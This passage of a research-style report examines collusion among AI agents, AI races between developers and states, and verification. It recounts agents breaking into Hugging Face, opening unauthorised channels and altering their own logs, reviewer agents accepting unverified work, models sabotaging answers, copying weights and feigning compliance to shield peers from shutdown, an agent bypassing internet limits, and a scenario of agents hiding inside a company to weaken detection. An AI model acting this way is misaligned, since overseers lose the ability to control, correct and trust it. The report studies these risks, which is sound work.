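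Nearly every condition on Drexler's list made collusion easier here. The agents were alike, could communicate freely and met repeatedly, and one agent's refusal could not ruin the plan. This fits his account of when AI systems will collude, but it doesn't test his claim that designers could prevent collusion by reversing those conditions.

OpenAI had also trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Its models normally collaborate through an official tool. But OpenAI found that in rare cases during training, agents had made their own channels when the tool was switched off, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The agents in July were therefore building on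 habits from training. OpenAI's training may have made its agents more inclined to collude, as well as more able to.

The agents were trying to pass a test. They often tried to get around automated checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people. At least 7% of the agents altered parts of the record of their own actions, apparently in small tests, although OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

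### Halfway to a takeover, or just too persistent

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It also says later tests showed that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems. On this view, the agents tried too hard to finish their tasks and had too few restrictions. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July.

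Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, takes a much more alarming view, speaking only for herself. Six months earlier, the publicly known cheating was of the kind where a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass. Compared with that, she wrote, the July incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, and expects them to be capable of this within about six months. They could then bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents might gradually gain control of it, and later of governments and armies that had come to depend on its models.

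thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, also sees the incident as what people worried about AI had long predicted. He writes that readers of LessWrong would have dismissed the same events in a story as too obvious.

Persistence explains why stuck agents kept searching, but not why some risked their own tasks to help others. Nor does it make the incident an outlier, since The Decoder reports that by May, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Developers will also keep giving persistent agents impossible tasks, because it is often hard to know in advance that a task is impossible.

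But Cotra's "halfway" is only an impression. The agents had broken into a company to pass a test, which may be much less than halfway to trying to control people. Some of them did work towards results they would never see and passed their notes to successors, which a lasting conspiracy would also require. But they did this to beat the test, and Cotra accepts that they were not trying very hard to hide from humans.

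Her strongest point is that the agents could have tried harder to hide their work. They altered their records to fool a scorer, but the same methods could mislead a person reading those records. Part of her interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is titled "The clearest warning shot we might ever get". If later agents hide their work better, investigators may find much less evidence in the records.

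## What experiments show about collusion between AI agents

The July incident happened once, so it can't show what the agents would have done without a message board, with a different reward, or alongside agents from another developer. Experiments can vary these conditions one at a time, but they use artificial tasks and much smaller groups, often just two agents.

### Sellers that split a market

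Much of this research goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020), in which simple learning programs set prices in competition with each other. Each program tried out prices, estimated the profit from each one, and increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging any messages. This kind of collusion is fragile, though. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites later work in which such programs stopped colluding when they met a new rival, because each had adapted to the one it trained with.

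Lin and colleagues (2024) replaced the learning programs with language models. Two firms, each run by a model, chose how much of two products to make, and each product's price fell as its total output rose. Each firm could make a different one of the products for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the firms couldn't communicate. In all ten runs reported for this set-up, each firm came to dominate the product it could make more cheaply.

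The firms have a motive to divide the market. In the experiment, the price of each product is 100 minus half the number of units sold. If each firm maximizes its own profit given the other's output, the firm with the lower cost for a product sells about 47 units of it and its rival about 27, at a price of 63.3. Each firm then earns about 1,444 per round from the two products together. If each firm instead makes only the product it can produce at lower cost, and makes 60 units of it, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800.

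*Institutional AI* repeats this experiment with newer models and tests two ways of preventing collusion. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs. The first condition had no rule against collusion. In the second, each firm's instructions banned it. In the third, a monitoring program issued warnings, fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit and, as a last resort, suspensions. Each condition had 90 runs. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms specialised and how concentrated sales were, compared with competitive levels.

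| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average score** | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| **Runs with strong or severe collusion** | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made almost no difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini scored higher with it (3.6) than without it (2.9). Ignoring the ban cost the firms nothing, whereas a fine can cost more than a firm gains by colluding. In the example above, dividing the market adds about 356 to a firm's profit each round, while a 35% fine on 1,800 takes away 630, so the fine deters a firm that thinks its chance of being fined is more than 56%. But the firms often changed course only after they were punished. The monitoring program acted in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines.

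A weakness of the experiment is that the program punished firms largely for specialisation and concentration, which the researchers also used to measure collusion. Each round, the firms received a notice listing what the program monitored. The result therefore shows that language models will avoid a measured behaviour when it costs them money, but they might have colluded in another way that the researchers did not measure.

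Specialisation doesn't always hurt customers either. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, firms often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. That put 85 units of each product on the market at a price of 57.5, below the competitive price of 63.3. Although the firms had divided the market, each earned about 1,438, slightly less than it would have by competing.

### Private channels in a team

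Unlike competing sellers, many AI agents will work in teams that are supposed to share a goal. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two members of such a team would favour each other if they could talk privately. The teams divided up software jobs, scheduled hospital patients or arranged meetings. The agents first discussed what to do, then each made its choices, which together determined the team's score. For comparison, the researchers ran the same tasks with only a public channel.

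The researchers measured collusion in two ways. First, they calculated how many more points each agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same, and compared the two agents that had a private channel with the others. If the pair missed out on an average of 1 point each and the others on 4, the pair had an advantage of 3. Second, they had GPT-5.4 read the messages and rate how collusive they looked, from 0 to 5.

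The researchers tested 19 models, first with ordinary instructions and then with an instruction to maximise the pair's joint reward. The table shows how many models did worse than in the comparison runs, meaning that the pair's advantage grew or the rating of its messages rose by at least 1 point.

| | Larger advantage | More collusive messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Private channel only** | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
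| **Private channel and instruction** | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models have some tendency to collude without being told to. The increase in 11 of the 19 models is weak evidence for this. If the private channel had no effect and each model's result were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, at least 11 would show an increase about one time in three. At least 15 would do so only about one time in 100, so the evidence that the instruction has an effect is much stronger.

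The models whose messages became most collusive were not the ones whose pairs gained most. Across the 19 models, the two measures were slightly negatively correlated (−0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it). Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude but then often make ordinary choices.

One reason for the gap is that plotters may lack the power to carry out their plan. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually achieved what the researchers had told them to do, while pairs of ordinary departments often failed because they had fewer options. Plotters can also get in each other's way. In the software task, some pairs told the rest of the team that they had authority over the work, but then both agents chose the job that was best for each of them and lost points because it was the same job.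 Agents could also drop a plan without being punished, since each task ended after one set of choices.

Conversely, some pairs gained an advantage although their messages looked innocent. The GPT-5.4 judge may have missed something, but two agents with an extra channel can also coordinate better. In one private message, an agent claimed a poster job that suited its skills and suggested that its partner pick something else to avoid duplicating work. A good colleague would write the same thing, and it could still leave the other agents with worse jobs. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk.

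In one test with Kimi K2, two agents gained a larger advantage when simply asked to maximise their joint reward than when urged to deceive and manipulate the others. People who look only for sinister messages could therefore miss the most successful pairs. Checking what the agents do is harder outside an experiment. The researchers knew which two agents might collude and what the best result for the team would be, but a company often would not know either.

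### Reviewers that stop asking for evidence

Collusion matters most for safety when one AI agent checks another's work. Shi and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which two agents each complete a task, such as looking for a bug in some code, and then accept or reject the other's work. They play ten rounds and remember the earlier ones. An agent may accept work only after receiving the complete log of how its partner did it. But a log is usually between 3,000 and 17,000 characters long, and an agent can send only about 1,000, so the agents can't accept any work without breaking this rule.

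The reward gives the agents an incentive to break it. An agent gets 10 points if its verdict matches whether the work was correct. In the version in *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the partner's work was correct about 87% of the time, so accepting it unseen earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting it unseen earned 1.3.

Neither agent accepted work without the log in the first round. But after rejecting good work, an agent was told that its verdict was wrong, and it then wrote a private note on what to learn from this. One wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and accepted the next piece of work. Across the ten models that Shi and colleagues tested, both agents accepted work without the log at least once in 93.6% of games.

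The models differed a lot in how often they colluded. On the ten sets of tasks that Luo and colleagues used for testing, Google's Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14% of rounds and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 85%. Claude Opus 4.6, which performed best of the ten models on the tasks themselves, colluded in 82%.

The reviews had become nearly useless, so there is a case for calling this collusion, though the term may seem harsh because the rule was impossible to follow and most of the accepted work was good. When Luo and colleagues ran the Chinese model Qwen3.6-27B, it rejected only 25% of the faulty work, a figure that includes games in which the agents could send the whole log. Anyone relying on those reviews would have been misled, even though neither agent had set out to deceive.

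An obvious remedy is to penalise an agent for accepting faulty work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting faulty work costs λ more. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, rejecting without the log is the better choice only when

(1 − p) − p > p − (1 − p)(1 + λ), or λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

As AI agents get better at their work, the extra penalty needed to make them keep checking it grows. The penalty must be above 11 points at p = 0.87, above 36 at p = 0.95, and above 196 at p = 0.99.

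Luo and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward that depended on the evidence. An agent lost a point for accepting work without the complete log, even if the work was good, and scored zero for rejecting it. With the log, it gained a point for a correct verdict and lost a point for a wrong one. The researchers also rewarded the agent for doing its own task correctly. In an earlier test without this reward, the model got worse at its tasks.

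The training used 192 six-round games. In new ten-round games, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%, while the share of tasks they completed correctly barely changed (from 87.0% to 86.5%). The trained agents still received the same feedback that their rejections were wrong. After 32% of such rejections, they concluded that they should relax the rule, compared with 78% before training. Even when they reached that conclusion, they accepted without the log in the next round only 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training.

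When the agents could send the whole log, the trained model was less strict and accepted work without a complete log in 33% of its verdicts, although many of those logs were nearly complete or in a slightly different format. Under a looser check, the figure was 21%. The researchers trained and tested the model on the same game. The model kept to the rule when they reworded it or changed the message limit, but they did not test other kinds of rule.

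### Collusion after the reward stops

Cahyono tested whether removing the incentive is enough to end collusion that has already started, using a version of the same game with three models. Once both agents in a pair had accepted each other's unverified work twice, Cahyono saved their memories and restarted the game from that point under different conditions. There were 15 saved pairs per model. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted each other's work without the log.

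| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward continues** | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| **Agents told that the reward has stopped** | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| **Penalty and a warning from an auditor** | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| **Reward stops and both memories are wiped** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude in any of their 450 rounds. The reward therefore started the collusion, and the agents' memories kept it going. None of the GPT-6-Luna pairs had made an explicit agreement, and only nine of the other 30 pairs had.

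Habit alone doesn't explain why the agents kept relaxing the rule once they had started. Cahyono also took pairs of agents from before they had started to collude, when they had mostly been rejecting each other's work, and changed the rule to allow acceptance based on a summary. The agents accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, immediately abandoning their record of following the old rule.

Replacing one of the two agents reliably ended the collusion only if the reward had also stopped. In that case, the newcomer always rejected unverified work, though the remaining agent still accepted it in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept unverified work too. With GPT-6-Luna, both agents had accepted at least twice within five rounds in 15 of 30 games, compared with two of 15 games between two new agents. Anyone who removes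 one colluding agent from a group may therefore also have to deal with what the others remember.

The most effective fix was to make the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs and planted faulty work, the agents that had been colluding accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, so they could still check work properly when the rule made sense. This suggests looking for impossible rules before blaming the agents, although a company may not know which of its rules are impossible.

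These figures may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono selected pairs that had started colluding within ten rewarded rounds. Pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily. The two studies also use the same game, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of review.

### Models that protect other models

An AI system might also favour other AI systems without any deal or reward. Laurito and colleagues (2025) found that language models tend to prefer text written by language models to text written by people. This could hurt people wherever models choose between job applications or business offers. But such a preference doesn't depend on identifying a text's author or aiming to help it. A model may just rate highly the style it was trained to produce.

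*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence of favouritism. It tested whether models would protect another model from shutdown. In one scenario, as described in Toback's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026), a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another AI agent. The researchers gave the models information about their past dealings with the other model but did not instruct them to protect it.

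All eight models tested sometimes protected another model from being shut down. They put errors in their answers, changed settings to prevent the shutdown, or tried to copy the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another computer. Some pretended to comply when they expected people to be watching. They protected even uncooperative models, but did so more often for cooperative ones, at rates of up to 99%. Dawn Song, who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the models worked out their relationship with the other model from documents they found during the task.

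The researchers offered two explanations to Fortune (2026): a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity." *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on LessWrong, tested five of the same models and confirmed the main findings. It also replaced the AI agent facing shutdown with a human employee who might be fired, and found no significant difference in how often the models intervened. That result fits a general aversion to harm better than loyalty to other AI systems, although the replication could have missed a small difference.

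The replication also tested Qwen3.5 models of different sizes. Larger models tended to protect others less, though not at every step up in size. This gives some reason to doubt that the behaviour will increase with ability, but the evidence comes from only one family of models.

The scenarios may also have influenced the results. OpenBrain is also the name of the company in AI 2027, and a model trained on that story or similar ones might continue the plot instead of behaving as it would in an ordinary job. Even so, a model that secretly disobeys an order is a problem for the people who gave it, whatever the cause.

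### Instructions, rewards and different models

Sorting these results by what prompted the behaviour shows where the evidence is strongest:

| What prompted it | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **An instruction** | Pairs told to maximise their joint reward gained an advantage in 15 of 19 models |
| **A reward** | Firms seeking profit divided markets; reviewers accepted work without the required evidence |
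| **Neither** | A private channel alone had an unclear effect; unrewarded reviewers never colluded; models protected others from shutdown |

The evidence is strongest for rewarded collusion, because no collusion began when Cahyono's comparison removed the reward. This kind is also the most worrying for developers, who routinely reward agents for results and may not notice that a rule stands in the way. The unprompted cases are harder to interpret. In the clearest of them, one model protects another, but the other does nothing in return. The protecting model might willingly join a plot, but the experiments don't show two models agreeing on one.

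Using different models did not reliably prevent collusion. In *Institutional AI*, pairs of firms run by different models divided the market about as much as pairs run by the same model. In Cahyono's game, when one colluder stayed and the newcomer was a different model, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 games. It returned faster with some newcomers than others, mostly because some models were already quicker to accept unverified work.

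This seems to conflict with the finding by Keppo and colleagues that more varied algorithms reduce collusion. But by Cahyono's account of that study, language models of different sizes still colluded, and collusion broke down when a language model faced one of the older learning programs. Models from rival companies may be too similar to provide the variety that Drexler wants.

Pairing agents with different training did reduce collusion. When Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained copy of the same model, the untrained agent still accepted work without the log in 69% of its verdicts, but the trained agent did so in only 8.5%. Because collusion required both agents, it fell from 65% of rounds to 8.5%.

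## Does rivalry lead states and developers to take greater risks?

Luo and colleagues had to retrain AI agents to make them keep checking each other's work. A developer that fears a rival may skip steps like this. Researchers who model AI races agree that hostility between competitors adds to the danger, but they disagree about whether a close race is always the most dangerous.

### What a lead is worth

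*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

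A team gets 1 point if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how able the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the other team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would be worth almost s − Δ points. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The other team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

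s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to 1. With hostility at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. A lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%.

The small lead is dangerous because the other team can gain by cutting safety to overtake. If the leader tried to stay at a safety level of 0.8, the other team could win with a level of almost 0.7, worth nearly 0.7 points, whereas letting the leader win would be worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The leader would have to cut its own safety in response, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the leader reached 0.2, where overtaking is worth no more to the other team than losing.

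This supports Aschenbrenner's case for a large national lead, but only if gaining the lead doesn't raise hostility too much. A lead of 0.2 with hostility at 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.5. If restrictions on chip exports raised the lead to 0.3 but doubled hostility to 0.8, the safety level would fall to 0.375.

### More teams and more information

The risk also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. In the model, each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more ability matters compared with cutting corners on safety.

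If no team knows anyone's ability, even its own, all n teams have the same chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

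| | Teams know nobody's ability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information generally raises the risk here because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a definite reason to cut corners. But it can also lower the risk. If μ and e are both 0.5, two teams face a 78% risk when each knows only its own ability and a 67% risk when both know everything. Adding teams can lower the risk too. With μ = 5, e = 0.5 and teams that know only their own ability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

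Nobody can measure e or μ for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that all teams start with equal prospects and agree on how dangerous the technology is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could have won a race, but a leading team that dismissed the danger might neglect safety precautions however far ahead it was.

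### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team makes one choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races between states, instead models two states that learn about a technology over time. Each state can deploy the technology now, wait to understand it better, or deploy a weaker version that it understands well. The most powerful version gives the best chance of winning, but also the greatest chance of a disaster that harms both states.

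President Eisenhower faced this kind of choice when he authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This allowed them to act even if they lost contact with him, but he knew it also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology safer can raise the total risk. In one of their examples, two equally advanced states with fairly low hostility (0.3) choose between a weaker and a more powerful version of a technology. The weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. Both states can stick to it as long as the powerful version's risk is above about 20%. If researchers reduce that risk from 21% to 16%, both states switch to the powerful version, and each use carries a 16% risk instead of 5%.

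The weaker version often fails, so the states may need several attempts. In the example, each attempt with it ends in disaster 5% of the time, in victory 45% of the time and in nothing the other 50%. If the states kept trying until an attempt ended in disaster or victory, the chance of disaster would be 5/50, or 10%. With the powerful version, 16% of attempts end in disaster, 79% in victory and 5% in nothing. The chance of disaster would then be 16/95, or about 17%, so the safety research has made the race more dangerous.

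The same research would be more likely to help between bitter enemies, because they would probably deploy the powerful version anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists should sometimes hold back small safety improvements until they can offer large ones. This advice is hard to follow because nobody knows where the thresholds lie for a real technology. Reducing hostility is a safer aim, because in the model it never raises the risk.

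Their other surprising result is that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In one example, a state that has only just learned to reach a given level of performance runs an 11% risk of disaster in doing so, while a more advanced state can reach the same level with a 1% risk. A state that is behind may gamble on its best technology if it hates losing and the gamble gives it a real chance of winning. If it catches up, it can compete with less risk. But if it is too weak to win by gambling, or doesn't much mind losing, it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous as it catches up.

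Restrictions that keep China several months behind could therefore make it either more patient or more reckless. Aschenbrenner's plan needs a lead so long that China would see no point in taking greater risks. Stafford and colleagues calculate the lowest level of risk that both states would be willing to stick to, so real states could take greater risks than that.

### An experiment with human players

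*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a race game in pairs. Each player ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward by one step and unsafe development by one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with how often the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

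The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who liked risk would choose unsafe development more often. The data supported neither prediction. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, they found that players tended to copy each other. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of choosing unsafe development next were almost twice as high if the other had just chosen it.

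The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made unsafe choices less likely when both players had just played safe, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 without this control). The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance.

The game also encouraged unsafe choices, because each player earned 2 points for the round if both chose unsafe development and only 1 if both chose safe development. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Since every player had a rival, the experiment can't show how much more careful people would be without one. Still, the copying suggests that one company's carelessness could spread to others.

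### A changed pledge and several pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous AI abilities. The company had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

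This is close to the rule that Armstrong and colleagues derived, under which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. If every leading company adopted it, none would have to pause in a close race, even if all would rather pause together. The change is good evidence that rivalry affects what companies promise, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has taken a risk it would otherwise have avoided. A company can also blame competitors for a decision it prefers for commercial reasons.

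A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work while rivals carried on. After OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it paused the reward-based training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also delayed its largest planned run of this training until 28 August.

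Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

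OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also gave up a planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the agent bypassed its limits, and Google announced a new model at the end of the month.

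If these companies were in a strict prisoner's dilemma, neither would have paused. But they gave up little in the summer pauses, which covered only part of each company's work, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training run. The September pause is stronger evidence against the simple models, because OpenAI set no end date and lost a release.

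All these pauses followed incidents. An agent that attacks other organisations exposes its developer to lawsuits and investigations, so the developer has selfish reasons to stop it. The companies might be less willing to stop for a danger that nobody has yet seen, especially if making AI safe took the many years that Lifland expects. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. That is sensible, but better safety measures can lead to riskier work in this way, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

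There is less evidence about states. Stafford and colleagues begin their paper with the physicists of the American atomic bomb project, who worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicists went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though some worry remained. Stafford and colleagues attribute the project partly to fear of a German bomb, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test. Fear of a rival may better explain why the project began than why it continued.

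### Language models in simulated crises

A state that has deployed a risky system may also have to make decisions about it in a crisis, perhaps with advice from AI. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, an early study, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play the governments of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and some built up arms against each other. In rare cases, models used nuclear weapons.

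That study had no human players to compare with the models. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China without nuclear options. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) says only that the models could be more aggressive, and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

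Payne ran 21 games in which newer models led two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself. In every turn, both sides announced what they would do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side reached the level of battlefield nuclear use in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each level, out of the 14 times it played a side:

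| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Battlefield nuclear use or higher** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Threat of all-out nuclear attack or higher** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **All-out nuclear war** | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Some of the games in the first row may have involved only threats, because the scale ranks a threat of all-out attack above battlefield use. Gemini chose all-out war in one of the three cases where it occurred. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a rule that simulated accidents turned its choice into all-out war.

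GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. In games without one, it rarely escalated and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a known final turn, it escalated to battlefield nuclear use every time and won six of eight. A state that expects to lose an AI race by a certain date might feel similar pressure to escalate, which is another instance of the commitment problem. But each deadline came with its own scenario, so other details of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

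The rules help explain why the models were so aggressive. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. None of the models ever chose one of the eight options for making concessions. This may reflect a general tendency to avoid concessions, but conceding also made a model more likely to lose this game.

Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use when they asked models single questions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and varied details such as which country the model was advising. Each model answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, but chose to use them in less than 2%.

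Part of the gap between the two studies comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or roughly 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in about 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the gap could come from the rules, each side reacting to the other, or the choice of models.

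The models' answers also varied between runs. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that asked such a system only once could get unusually dangerous advice without knowing it was unusual. The models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. This may be a bias, or the models may have been imitating the countries' different policies.

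GLM and Gemini refused to join an agreement limiting nuclear weapons about 70% of the time, while ERNIE and GPT agreed in more than half of their answers. But the models could only choose to cooperate or not. When the researchers let them suggest an alternative, 14 of 24 answers did, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a model look more opposed to arms control than it is.

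These simulations are weak evidence of what governments would do. A model in a game has no population to protect, and nobody dies if it makes a mistake. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so an AI system would more likely be one adviser among many than the decision-maker. Nobody has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, though Payne points out that this may be partly luck. The simulations are more useful for testing how AI advisers behave, though the results may not apply to newer models.

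### When an accident looks like an attack

In Payne's games, a nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, so the other side saw the action and had to guess whether its rival had intended it. Accidents happened in 86% of the games.

An AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer system would create the same problem. Suppose a government finds an intruder in its military network during a crisis. Ignoring a real attack would cost it 50 points, and retaliating for an accident would cost it 20. If the chance of a real attack is p, retaliating is better on average when

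50p > 20(1 − p), or p > 2/7,

which is about 29%. In quiet times the government might put p at 5% and wait. In the middle of a dispute over Taiwan it might put p at 40% on exactly the same evidence. The threat of sabotage under mutual assured AI malfunction would raise p further.

An investigation could settle the question, but it takes time. OpenAI noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only six days after Hugging Face locked them out, so until then it could not have told anyone that the attack was an accident. Governments might have only minutes to respond if they thought an intruder was disabling their defences. If both sides used automated defences, a flash war like the one Critch imagines could start before anyone worked out who was responsible.

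Tracing the attack to a model wouldn't settle who was responsible either. An American model can run on rented computers in another country, for a customer of any nationality. Stafford and colleagues note that criminals have stolen and used hacking tools that the American government developed. Even if the agent clearly belonged to an American company, China would have to decide whether the company had lost control of it or the government had sent it.

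The American government could say that it was an accident, perhaps through the incident channel it announced with China in September 2026. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. This is Fearon's problem of private information. In one of Payne's games, for example, Claude reasoned after an accident of its own that the accident "may actually provide cover" for an escalation it then intended. To be believed, a government would need to show evidence such as the agent's records, which might also reveal how advanced its AI research was. Rivalry makes governments less willing to share those records and less likely to believe each other without them.

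## Can rival states reach an agreement on AI and check it?

The United States and China haven't said which incidents their planned AI incident channel will cover or what a warning must contain. Any stricter agreement would require each side to check what the other is doing with its computers, and most of the tools for that are still at the research stage.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the talks produced no joint statement.

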